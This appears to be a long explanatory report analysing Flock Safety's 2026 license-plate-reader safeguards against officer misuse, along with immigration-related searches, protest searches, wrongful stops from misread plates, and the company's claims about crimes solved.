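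Retention also has no effect on hot-list alerts, which show an officer where a car is now. Langley announced the case-code requirement for searches and did not mention custom hot lists. If officers can still add a plate to a hot list without a case code, an officer could use alerts instead of searches to follow an ex-wife's car.

Flock's statistics on retention are hard to interpret because they describe different sets of searches. Langley wrote that police run more than 90 percent of searches *without a full plate* within a week. Another Flock statement, which the ACLU quoted, gives roughly 90 percent for *all* searches. A stalker usually knows the full plate, as does a detective following a known suspect, so if the figure covers only searches by description or partial plate, it doesn't show how far back either of them looks.

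Critics still liked the shorter retention period more than the other changes. EFF (2026) called it the most consequential part of the package, and the ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, said it may be a step in the right direction. But existing customers, who run nearly all of the cameras now in use, keep their current periods unless they opt in. Langley called those periods "democratically approved." That may be true where a council voted on them, but a department that accepted Flock's 30-day default may never have asked anyone to approve it.

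Robert Frommer objected in a statement from the Institute for Justice (2026) that Flock only suggests seven days and leaves the decision to the police. Flock told Hawley that agencies need approval from an elected governing body or official to keep data longer, according to TechSpot, and that its maximum is one year. About 3 percent of its police customers keep records for more than 30 days. The approval requirement partly answers Frommer's objection, but most US sheriffs are themselves elected, so a sheriff might be able to approve his own request.

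Cost may influence customers' choice of retention period more than persuasion does. Flock has charged at least some customers for longer retention, as EFF pointed out, and some towns may not want to pay. Flock is also offering Evidence Mode free to customers who adopt the seven-day period.

### How Evidence Mode could weaken the seven-day limit

Detectives would lose useful records in longer investigations if the system deleted everything after a week. Langley wrote that Evidence Mode will let them preserve "specific ALPR data" for an active investigation in cold storage, an archive separate from the searchable database.

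The ACLU quoted a broader description by Flock, in which the system keeps the data for longer than a week whenever a search has a case number. Suppose a detective searches for blue Corollas near a burglary and gets 200 sightings. Under Langley's description of Evidence Mode, the detective would save the few that show the suspect's car. Under the broader one, the system might save all 200, most of them showing people unconnected to the burglary. In the ACLU's worst case, the system preserves all the data a search runs through, which could mean keeping the whole network's records indefinitely.

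This question matters more because, from January, every search except an emergency one is supposed to carry a case code. If a code is enough to trigger preservation, nearly every search will preserve its results, including one by an officer who invented the code to look up his ex-wife. The seven-day limit would then mainly protect drivers nobody had searched for.

EFF interprets the feature more favorably, as requiring police to connect older data to an active investigation before they can keep it, and Langley's wording supports this. Flock could settle the question by publishing exactly what a detective saves, who approves it and when the system deletes it.

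### Limiting outside searches by offense

Offense filtering lets a city choose which crimes other agencies may investigate with its cameras. In Langley's example, City A lets City B search its camera data for cases involving a stolen vehicle, a missing person or a violent crime, but blocks searches related to immigration enforcement. Langley told Rankin and Lauer that cities could then use the system in a way "consistent with community values."

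Offense filtering gives the department that owns the cameras some control over outsiders, filling a gap that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, identified in 2025. In a letter to Langley that his office published, Wyden warned that a department could make its own officers choose from a menu of reasons but couldn't control the reasons that officers elsewhere gave.

But the filter depends on the outsider telling the truth. The ACLU said it could provide "a false sense of security," because officers had easily evaded Flock's earlier filter by typing a harmless reason. Flock said the menu it introduced in December 2025 would help guard against prohibited uses, but the menu also gives a dishonest officer a list of acceptable answers. EFF expects the filter to be easier to bypass than the retention limit.

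The filter should still work on officers who report their purpose honestly. An officer who selects an immigration offense because he sees nothing wrong with it won't get any data from City A. A stalker is unlikely to report his real purpose. The filter also covers only searches by other agencies, so it wouldn't stop an officer from looking up his girlfriend on his own town's cameras.

### Flags and lockouts

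Audit Assistance looks for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate, so it should work best against the heaviest users. OECD's *Indiana Deputy Charged for Misusing AI License Plate Reader to Stalk Individual* (2026) describes a former deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, who faces charges over more than 2,000 searches for a single plate, allegedly his girlfriend's. At a minimum, the tool should flag a pattern like this.

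A flag only notifies an administrator, who may be on vacation or have 40 other notices to read, so the searches can continue. The planned lockout may be the most valuable addition because it would suspend the officer's account before the administrator's review. If the limit were 20 searches for one plate in a week, an officer searching for that plate a dozen times a day would lose access on the second day.

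Flock has not published the limit, and choosing one is difficult. A detective looking for a kidnapper might also search for the same car 20 times, and a lockout mid-search could be dangerous. A limit high enough to avoid such cases would let a patient stalker stay below it. In Deer Park, Texas, a police officer searched for one plate 165 times over several months with no connected investigation, according to Safe Schools for Alex, a school-safety group. That is probably no more than one or two searches a day. The officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, whose case The Marshall Project reported, is accused of only five unauthorized searches, and many honest detectives search for a plate that many times.

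The software could solve part of this problem by comparing plates with names. Eric Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, told Security Management that departments should pay special attention when an officer searches for his own plate or for one tied to a spouse, former partner, relative or acquaintance. A department could keep a list of the vehicles registered at its officers' home addresses and check every search against it. That would catch a single search for a wife's car, but not one for the car of an ex-girlfriend who had never lived with the officer. The list would also contain sensitive information about officers' families and would need protection.

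The main criticism of Audit Assistance is that the people who receive its notices may be understaffed. Frommer said in the Institute for Justice's statement that audits can't be effective in that situation, which the firm says it found in its lawsuit against Norfolk. The software does reduce the reading, since an administrator can review ten flagged searches a week much more easily than 100,000 log entries. But someone still has to look up who owns each car and ask the officer about it, and Flock can't do that for the department.

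Security Management similarly argued that the success of the whole package will depend on police departments setting up proper reviews. Atstupenas said that the certainty of a review deters officers, rather than the severity of the penalty. He recommends auditing at random times and suspending an officer's access during an investigation. His view suggests that the automatic lockout could prevent more misuse than the harsher criminal penalties Langley has called for, if officers know about it and see it happen to colleagues.

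Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that a balance between privacy and crime prevention was "more likely to come from department policy than company changes." He is right that only a department can question or fire an officer. But departments had been able to use case codes for a year and Audit Assistance for four months, and most had not turned on the audit tool when Flock decided to require it. Flock's rule will at least reach departments that would never have written a good policy themselves.

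EFF objected that the audit tools address a problem Flock created by building a system that tracks every car. Better auditing can't resolve that objection, which is an argument for fewer cameras or none. But a city that intends to keep its cameras can still judge the tools by how much misuse they catch.

The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to find out. The evaluator could run the software on old logs that contain proven misuse, mixed with logs from departments that have checked every search by hand, and count how many offenders the tool flagged, how many it missed and how many honest officers it would have locked out. Flock wouldn't have to publish the tool's criteria, so the test would not help stalkers avoid detection.

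### What a case code can prove

Langley now says he was wrong to resist mandatory case codes. He called them "such an obvious way to curb abuse" in an interview with Engadget and conceded that "we got this one wrong," according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*. He wrote that results from agencies already using them were "promising," but gave no figures.

The codes should deter casual misuse most. An officer who wants to know where his neighbor goes on Saturdays currently has to pick an offense from a menu. Under the new rule, he will also have to enter a number from his department's records system, connecting the neighbor to a specific case. Some officers will decide that their curiosity isn't worth creating a false record that could be used against them.

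A more determined officer can copy the case number of any open burglary. Langley has not said whether Flock's software will check that a code exists, or that the car is connected to the case. If the software accepts any text, officers may fill in the new field as carelessly as they did the old one.

The ACLU asked how making "an ineffective voluntary security measure mandatory" would improve it. That criticism is partly unfair, because a case code, unlike the word "investigation," gives a supervisor a file to check. Atstupenas recommends checking officers' stated reasons against case records.

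Someone has to do this check, and opening a file for every search would take far too long in a large department. A random sample would be more realistic. If a supervisor checks 2 percent of searches against the case files, and an officer enters a false code for 100 searches, there is about an 87 percent chance that the supervisor will check at least one of them. For five searches, the chance is about 10 percent. These chances would be the same if the supervisor only read log entries at random, but checking a search against its case file is far more likely to expose a lie.

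Audit Assistance looks for searches for one plate under several case numbers, so it may also flag an officer who falsely cites a different burglary each time. Using the same number every time avoids that warning sign, but anyone who opens the case file can see that all his searches were improper.

The emergency bypass is necessary because an officer looking for an abducted child may not have a case number yet, but it is also an obvious way around the rule. Flock will flag every emergency search for the administrator. In a small town with two emergencies a month, this makes the bypass riskier for a stalker than entering a false code, but in a big city with dozens every day, one more might not stand out. A department could mostly close this loophole by requiring officers to add the case number within a day or two.

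### Borrowed and stolen log-ins

Flock made multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the user's phone, mandatory at the beginning of August, before the rest of the package. It had turned this on by default for new customers in November 2024, and 97 percent of its police customers were using it before the mandate, according to TechCrunch's *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers*. The other 3 percent had declined it for "reasons specific to them," said Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley.

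The mandate therefore changed nothing for most agencies, but the holdouts mattered because an intruder who got into any one of them could reach many other agencies' cameras. TechCrunch reported that a security researcher, Benn Jordan, had given lawmakers a screenshot of a Russian cybercrime forum allegedly selling access to Flock log-ins. A buyer with only a password should no longer be able to get in.

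An officer inside the department has easier ways around multi-factor authentication. In Indianapolis, Matthew Binford said he had used the account of a colleague who was already logged in on his laptop. The colleague would have already entered the second code, so the check would not have stopped Binford. In Effingham County, Georgia, a former sheriff's employee is accused of using the county's system after he left. If his account was still open and the code went to his own phone, multi-factor authentication would have let him in.

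Departments can deal with both problems by closing accounts on an employee's last day and logging users out after a few idle minutes. Audit Assistance might also detect that an account is active while its owner is off duty. The lockout would then stop the searches, but the administrator would have to find out who had made them before disciplining anyone.

### A chief who reviews his own searches

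The agency's administrator makes the final decision in Audit Assistance, the lockout and the emergency bypass. A police chief who is also the administrator can dismiss a notice about himself, restore his own access and approve his own use of the bypass. Langley has not said whether Flock will send such cases to someone else.

While Michael Steffman was a subordinate in Braselton, Georgia, a lockout might have stopped him within days, but once he became chief, he might have been able to restore his own access.

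Flock could require each agency to name a second reviewer outside the police department, such as the city manager or the county prosecutor, and send that person every notice about a chief, sheriff or administrator. This would add little work, because few people hold those positions. Elected sheriffs would be harder to cover because they usually don't answer to a city or county manager, so a state agency might have to review notices about them.

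The company seems reluctant to judge its customers. It told Hawley that customers decide whether a search was justified and whether to punish the employee, and that it keeps no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse." The Next Web reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, described the August package as the same "Just Trust Us" policy with a fresh coat of paint. That description is too harsh for an ordinary officer with an honest supervisor, because the new controls would subject him to much more scrutiny. It is accurate for a chief, because residents have to trust him as much as they did before the controls.

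Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, called the changes "better than the opposite" and asked for judicial checks on access. He told Security Management that police who break the rules should lose the technology. A judge or outside reviewer would be especially useful in these departments because neither works for the chief.

### What Bishop Fox found

Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to do a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Security Testing 2026*, reported 36 issues in Flock's cameras, apps, cloud systems and source code. Bishop Fox had confirmed fixes for 24 of them by September 22, including both issues rated critical and all seven rated high.

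Flock's first-generation Falcon cameras run Android 8.1, an old version of Google's operating system, and the company has decided not to change that. Chris Castaldo, Flock's security chief, said the company writes its own security patches for these cameras and doesn't need to replace them. Flock also added a safeguard against a known attack that let someone who had stolen an older camera extract the images stored on it. Castaldo said no outsider gained access to customer data as a result of the test.

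His figures don't quite match. The post's summary lists 36 issues, 24 of them fixed, but its breakdown by severity covers 28 issues and describes 25 as fixed. Some of the other eight issues may have been too minor to rate, but that wouldn't explain the extra fix. Customers can download the full report, while the public has only the summary.

The test also ran from January to March 2026, before Flock launched Audit Assistance or announced the August controls. It measured how well Flock keeps hackers out, which is important for a database of billions of plate sightings, but not how well the company detects an officer who logs in properly and searches for his wife. Publishing the results in September kept one of Langley's promises, but the test was not the independent evaluation of the audit tool that the ACLU requested.

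The vulnerability disclosure program gives outside researchers a safe way to report security flaws and get credit for finding them. A researcher might discover a flaw that lets users hide searches from the log, but the program isn't designed to find officers who misuse a system that is working as intended.

### The rollout by December 2026

Some agencies acted before the deadline. Safe Schools for Alex reported that Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, adopted the new safeguards. The county sheriff's office suspended three deputies' access to Flock on August 14, the day after Langley's announcement, while it reviewed their searches.

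At the beginning of December, the two most important requirements, Audit Assistance and case codes, had not yet taken full effect. Flock's copy of Langley's post, updated on November 11, still listed the end of the year as the deadline for both. In August, well over half of Flock's customers had yet to turn on the audit tool. The company can presumably activate the software from Atlanta, but thousands of departments will also need someone who knows what to do with the notices. Flock announced its latest round of job cuts on December 2, which may leave fewer people to train the departments.

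It will be difficult to tell whether the controls work, because the number of known cases will probably rise in early 2027 as more departments receive notices about searches their officers made earlier. A better measure would be how many searches an officer runs before someone stops him. If that number falls from hundreds to ten or twenty, the controls are working, even if arrests go up. Flock says it has no overall count of misuse, so it could not currently report this figure for the whole network.

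### Whether rivals followed

Langley invited the rest of the industry to meet the same standard, but none of Flock's main rivals appears to have announced a comparable package by early December. Senator Hawley extended his investigation to Motorola Solutions, Axon and Verkada, a maker of security cameras. *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*, published by his office, quotes him telling Motorola's chief executive that the company's internal policies were "in practice, the only safeguards for hundreds of millions of Americans."

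Some rivals may already have similar controls that they haven't advertised, and a police department can require case numbers whatever system it uses. But if the rivals are less strict, a department that finds Flock's case codes and lockouts annoying has a reason to switch. EFF said nothing would stop Flock from reversing its changes if police customers began to leave for other vendors. Langley has called for states to require auditing of all police technology, which would remove the temptation to reverse the changes and spare Flock from competing with less strict companies.

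## What other complaints fed the anger at Flock?

Much of the anger at Flock was over two problems unrelated to stalking. Police departments approved searches that many residents objected to, especially for immigration enforcement, and officers stopped innocent drivers, often at gunpoint, because of mistaken alerts. Better auditing would leave both problems largely in place because neither comes from a rogue officer misusing the system. The supervisor who reviews an immigration search may have ordered it, and an officer who stops the wrong car may have been using the system as intended.

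### How local plate records reached immigration agents

ICE has no contract with Flock, but immigration agents have obtained plate records through local police. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) examined records from more than 30 agencies in Washington State and described three routes. At least eight agencies shared their records directly with Border Patrol (the "front door"). Local officers also ran searches for immigration agents (the "side door"). Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it (the "back door").

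Some local officers gave federal agents their Flock log-ins. Senator Wyden's office described several cases in which agents used them to run immigration searches. In Loveland, Colorado, police let the federal firearms bureau, ATF, use their account for ICE-related searches, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. The search log records only the account, so another department would have had trouble telling such a search from a local one.

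Police can also turn on ICE's "Immigration Violator" hot list in Flock's settings. When a listed car passes a camera, Flock alerts the local department but not ICE. The department can then call ICE. The list includes plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. EFF found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list even though their public portal named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

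The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that police from around the country searched Denver's Flock records nearly 1,400 times for immigration-related reasons in 2024 and 2025. The true number is probably higher, since officers could have entered vague reasons for other immigration searches.

Whether such a search is legal depends on the state. Florida state troopers openly help ICE. Washington bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, and a 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, according to IPM News' *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*. But Flock's network connected cameras in all these states, so an officer's routine search could break the law in the state where the cameras were.

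### Flock's pilots with federal agencies

Flock had also given immigration agencies direct access to its network, which it at first denied. When reporters asked about Loveland police sharing records with Border Patrol, Flock said that ICE, Border Patrol and its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had no direct access, according to 9NEWS's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. In August 2025 the station reported that CBP did have access, through a pilot program. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that logs from three police departments showed CBP regularly searching more than 80,000 cameras. One department said it hadn't known it was sharing data with CBP.

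In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (August 25, 2025), Langley acknowledged "limited pilots" with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, and that Flock had paused them the week before. He also admitted that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" and that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users.

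Flock told Wyden's office that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had also had access, and that "due to internal miscommunication" it had wrongly told customers it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security. Wyden accused the company of deceiving its customers. The Illinois secretary of state, whose audit of 12 police agencies had uncovered CBP's access, said that Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot, according to Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). If so, the false statements may have been honest mistakes, but Flock could not reliably tell towns who could see their data when its leaders didn't know that CBP was searching the network.

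It is also unclear how limited the pilots were. Flock told Wyden's office that CBP had run about 200 searches and HSI about 175. The University of Washington researchers reported thousands of Border Patrol searches in local logs between May and August 2025, by dozens of users. Double counting might explain part of the gap, because a nationwide search adds a line to the log of every department it covers. Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 Washington agencies, so 200 searches could have produced up to 3,400 lines in their logs. Either count understates how much CBP could see, because a single search could cover tens of thousands of cameras.

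The pilot probably also explains the "back door." According to Wyden's office, CBP could use National Lookup, so a department that had joined it to share records with other police may have opened its cameras to Border Patrol without realizing it. The logs of at least six Washington agencies contained no Border Patrol searches, so not every customer was exposed.

The purpose of the searches is harder to establish. Some Border Patrol agents entered "immigration" as their reason, while others entered "narcotics trafficking" or just "targeting." WSB-TV noted that the Illinois secretary of state did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants.

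### What changed after the pilots

Flock put federal agencies in a separate category of users and said it would no longer include them in statewide or nationwide searches. Local departments could still share with them directly. In California, Flock had already blocked new sharing with agencies in other states in June 2025. It admitted to California police in February 2026 that some communities' records had gone out of state before then.

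The company also closed a gap that Wyden's staff had asked about. Until August 18, 2025, officers whose agencies had chosen to require a case number could search other agencies' cameras without giving a reason. Flock's filter for immigration and abortion searches checked the stated reason, so it could not have stopped searches that gave none.

Local police could still run searches for ICE. By August 2026 ICE had cooperation agreements covering more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). A Florida state trooper told the newspaper that when ICE agents call him about a man they want to arrest and the man's car, he checks in Flock where the car has been and what time it usually appears. He said he does this if the agents can show him an arrest or deportation warrant.

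The trooper's account weakens Flock's argument that its cameras only take photographs at single points in time. A few such photographs were enough for him to work out a driver's routine.

Flock says that communities control federal access to their data. In November 2026 it also called itself the only major plate-reader company without a Homeland Security contract (Wilkins 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). But ICE agents can get the data without a contract by asking a state trooper. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said that ICE had obtained thousands of lookups through local police, and about three dozen members of Congress complained to ICE's acting director in late October. The offense filter that Flock announced in August 2026 lets a city block immigration searches by outside agencies, but it works only if the officers running the searches enter the offense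 honestly.

Wyden had concluded by October 2025 that abuse was "inevitable" and advised communities to remove the cameras. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that the number of "credibly alleged abuses" across 6,000 communities was statistically negligible, the Oregon public radio station KLCC reported. But people were also upset by many searches that the police considered proper. By February 2026, residents of several cities were demanding an end to the cameras because they feared helping a federal deportation campaign, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

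### "Had an abortion, search for female"

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, gave this reason for two Flock searches. According to logs that EFF obtained, the first search covered a week of records from 17,684 cameras, and the second, the nationwide search, went back a month.

Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated that she was a missing person and said she had never been under criminal investigation.

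Police records contradict much of this. The woman's partner called the sheriff's office about two weeks after the abortion, and deputies opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus." They collected his photographs and the envelope the pills came in. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and it told them state law didn't allow it. The lead detective's sworn affidavit mentions neither a worried family nor blood at the scene.

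The sergeant, who never went to the house, explained himself in a report dated June 5, after the search had become national news. He wrote that officers had told him about a large amount of blood, that the partner's call didn't make sense, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. A week after the search, the woman told the sheriff's office that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. He now faces charges.

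So the sergeant may well have been worried about her. But he didn't explain in his report why he typed "had an abortion," and both searches carried the case number of the death investigation. Whatever his motive, he was also helping his colleagues look for a woman whose abortion they were investigating, at the request of a man she says had nearly killed her.

404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes later records showing that deputies also discussed a possible lawsuit against the company that had supplied the pill. Flock responded that, according to the case report, the authorities had explicitly said they could not charge the woman. They did say this, but they learned it by asking whether they could charge her, and they kept the investigation open until mid-June.

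Langley told Forbes that the family "used Flock to help find her" and that everything had worked as it should. But according to the sergeant's report, the cameras showed that she had been in Dallas earlier but gave no recent location, and she eventually came to the sheriff's office herself.

### Searches connected to protests

EFF also analyzed more than 12 million searches that police logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests, including the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. Tulsa's police department logged at least 38 of these searches. Police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road around the time of a No Kings protest.

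Some of these searches were meant to protect demonstrators. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests. Others are harder to justify from the log. On the day of a rally about immigration policy, police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for a car from Tennessee and gave "protest veh" as the reason. Border Patrol ran seven searches for a motorist who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles. The agency also accused him of forcing one to brake hard, and he faced federal charges over the incident.

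The hundreds of protest-related searches EFF counted were fewer than one in 10,000 of the 12 million total. But EFF could count only searches in which the officer mentioned a protest or something similar, and about 20 percent of all the searches had vague reasons such as "investigation." The logs prove that police used the cameras in connection with protests, but not that they routinely used them to identify everyone who attended.

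Flock has also promoted its products for monitoring protests. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a 2025 webinar in which a Flock manager asked police to imagine they were the commander at a No Kings protest. She showed them a dashboard with live video of the event and said it let police watch without officers on the ground "making it worse." Her example used video rather than plate readers, but the software can display data from both. Keeping officers at a distance may calm a tense crowd, although demonstrators might prefer to know that police are watching them.

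### Innocent drivers stopped because of mistaken alerts

In June 2026, police in Scotts Bluff, Nebraska, stopped Tim Esterdahl, a car journalist, because of a misread plate on the Range Rover he was testing. The same month, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked another car writer who was testing a Range Rover for days after a similar misreading. They then detained him and his wife in a Kohl's parking lot.

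Both cases appear in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The law firm searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed their guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake. The list has since grown to 36 entries.

Misreading a single character on a license plate can lead police to stop the wrong driver. In Morristown, Tennessee, a Flock camera read the letter O as a zero, and police held a three-year-old girl's grandparents at gunpoint while she watched from the car. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

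Errors have led police to stop some drivers more than once. In DeKalb County, Georgia, police stopped a woman twice in her new car after Flock cameras wrongly flagged it for insurance violations. In Colorado, officers repeatedly pulled over three drivers because someone had mistakenly put their plate numbers on a hot list.

Cameras caused only about a third of the mistakes in the firm's review. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. For example, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock's system showed them a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles from the scene at the time. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

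The Institute for Justice is suing two cities over their cameras, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases. But it is probably right that 27 is an undercount, because no comprehensive database of these errors exists. The institute found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published reports on them.

### Fewer than nine errors per million alerts

In his August 2026 post, Langley responded to a story about the wrongful stop of an auto journalist. He wrote that "an alert is a lead, not a conclusion" and that, with all its safeguards, the system produces fewer than 9 "human-reported errors" per million alerts.

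He didn't say how many alerts Flock sends. At 10 million a year, his rate would mean up to 90 reported errors, and at 100 million, up to 900. If even a small share of those ended in stops at gunpoint, the Institute for Justice's list would be far from complete.

The figure also includes only "human-reported" errors. An officer who sees that the plate in an alert doesn't match and drives on may never report the error. Nobody reports errors in alerts that aren't followed up, but those alerts still count toward the million. Langley did not say whether an outdated hot list or an officer's typing mistake counts as an error.

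Other published figures are much worse, partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, August 2026 | Errors that people reported, as a share of all alerts | Under 0.0009% |
| Flock's claimed camera accuracy | Passing plates that cameras fail to capture accurately | 7% |
| Oak Park, Illinois | Stops after a Flock alert in which police released the driver because of data problems | A third or more, typically |
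| Roseville, California | Misread plates, as a share of alerts about stolen cars and felonies | 71% |

Roseville is the most direct comparison because its figure is also a share of alerts. Its police received 1,427 alerts over two years, and the cameras had misread the plate in about 1,000 of them. At Langley's rate, a city with that many alerts would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one reported error. The Institute for Justice dates the Roseville case to January 2023, and Flock's filters may have improved since then. But that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so most misreadings probably never become "human-reported errors."

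A camera that is right most of the time can still send mostly wrong alerts, because very few passing cars are on a hot list. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are listed, and the camera misreads 1 percent of plates, or 10,000. If one in 50 of those misreadings matches a listed plate, officers get 200 false alerts and about 100 correct ones. Flock reduces false alerts by filtering out low-confidence readings and checking the issuing state.

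The Institute for Justice's most alarming figure is its calculation that 93 percent accuracy implies well over a billion inaccurate readings a month. This is less serious than it sounds because nearly all of those readings would match no hot list and lead to no stop.

### When the camera reads the plate correctly

An accurate camera can also send police after an innocent driver if the hot list is out of date. In Hercules, California, in 2018, police had recovered a stolen rental car, but nobody had updated the list. The rental company rented it out again, a camera made by one of Flock's competitors flagged it, and officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint. Officers in Greenville, South Carolina, detained two women in 2022 after a similar failure with another recovered rental car. In a 2023 case in Jackson Township, Ohio, the alert came from a Flock camera.

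None of the safeguards Langley described would catch this kind of error, because the mistake is in the list. The camera reads the plate with high confidence, the plate and state both match the list, and the officer who looks at the car sees the same number. The agency that entered the plate has to remove it.

Flock's August 2026 controls don't address the problem, since they mostly concern searches. A department could reduce the risk by putting an expiration date on every plate in its own custom hot lists, so that someone has to renew each entry. For stolen cars, the officer or a dispatcher could call the agency that listed the plate before the stop and ask whether it is still looking for the car. The officer might not have time for this in an emergency. But when an officer is following a rental car that nobody has reported doing anything dangerous, a few minutes' delay seems justified to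 avoid pointing a gun at the wrong person.

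## How much do the cameras help police solve crimes?

The cameras clearly help police solve some crimes, but nobody knows how many of those crimes would have gone unsolved without them. In the best study so far, car thefts fell by about 11 percent in the year after police departments turned on their first Flock cameras. The evidence for other crimes is much weaker. Langley called officers' misuse an acceptable trade-off when weighed against a million investigations a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many crimes the cameras solved.

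### What the million counts

In August 2026 Langley wrote that Flock assists police in "more than one million crimes solved annually." Flock explains the number in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), which describes a survey of nearly 700 police customers. There the company claims only to have "supported" about a million investigations and incidents in 2025. These include cases that police solved with Flock's help, cases in which they only ran a search, help for neighboring departments, and drone flights. Flock says in a footnote that the figures are "directional estimates rather than audited totals."

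Flock also used the survey to estimate that it assisted in about 20 percent of the cases that police cleared in its customers' jurisdictions. Clearing a case usually means making an arrest. For the estimate, 307 agencies guessed what share of their solved cases had involved Flock. The company gave more weight to agencies with more cases and then extrapolated to all its customers.

Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) made a similar claim, putting the number of solved crimes at 700,000 a year. Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently," according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had found police departments' data "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical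 analysis. The newer survey has much the same weakness, because agencies that kept no record of Flock's role could only estimate it.

The two claims are also hard to reconcile. If a million solved crimes were 20 percent of the total, police in Flock's jurisdictions would have solved five million. But if 700,000 crimes were 10 percent of all reported crime, only seven million were reported nationwide. Flock says its customers cover a little over 40 percent of national crime, or about three million crimes, and that most reported crimes go unsolved. Police in those jurisdictions would then have solved fewer than 1.5 million crimes, and Flock would have assisted in 20 percent of them, or fewer than 300,000. The 2024 study may have counted fewer types of offense, so the true number could be higher, but it is probably well below a million.

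Even an accurate count of assists would not show how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras. If a detective already has a suspect's name and uses Flock to confirm that the suspect's car was near the scene, the case counts the same as one with no other lead. Some apparent successes also turn out to be mistakes. In Bow Mar, Colorado, an officer issued a summons to Chrisanna Elser over a stolen package because a Flock camera had correctly recorded her truck in town around the time of the theft. The department dropped the case after she spent two weeks gathering evidence of her innocence.

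Langley's figures for July 2026, over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars, have the same problem. Some missing people would have turned up anyway. The 20,000 cars would be more than a third of a typical month's thefts, since Americans reported about 650,000 vehicles stolen in 2025, or roughly 54,000 a month. But Langley wrote that Flock had "detected" the cars, which may only mean that a camera read the plate, whether or not an officer reached the car.

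### The search for the Brown University gunman

Surveillance technology was of little help to police in the first days after the shooting at Brown University, according to *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025). The gunman had walked away from campus in a mask, and police didn't know he had a car.

The tip about the gray Nissan came from a man known as John, who had argued with the gunman near the campus before the shooting. NHPR's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* (2025) reported that he described the car on Reddit on December 15 and that investigators saw the post two days later. They spotted the Nissan in security videos they already had, got its plate number from Flock's records, and found the gunman dead the next day.

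Flock therefore helped mainly by turning a description of a car into a plate number. Police might have identified the gunman by asking rental companies about gray Nissans with Florida plates, but that would probably have taken longer. The time saved didn't prevent another killing. The gunman had murdered an MIT professor on the evening of December 15, before investigators saw the Reddit post, and had probably been dead for days when police found him. WBUR (2025) reported that he had also stuck a Maine plate over the rental car's own after leaving Rhode Island. A hot-list alert for the Florida plate might have missed him.

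In another prominent case, police used Flock to track and arrest a former North Carolina officer who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival. Rankin and Lauer reported that a grand jury declined to charge him in June 2026. The cameras may have helped prevent a shooting, but he might never have carried out the threat.

### A case-by-case count in Woodburn, Oregon

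Police in Woodburn, Oregon, had access to Flock from March to November 2025. Afterward the department read through its reports on every investigation in which officers had used the system. Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) gives these results:

| Investigations | Number | Share of all investigations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,910 | 100% |
| Officers used Flock | 354 | 18.5% |
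| Reports stated whether it helped | 115 | 6.0% |
| Flock contributed | 81 | 4.2% |
| Flock led directly to an arrest | 16 | 0.8% |

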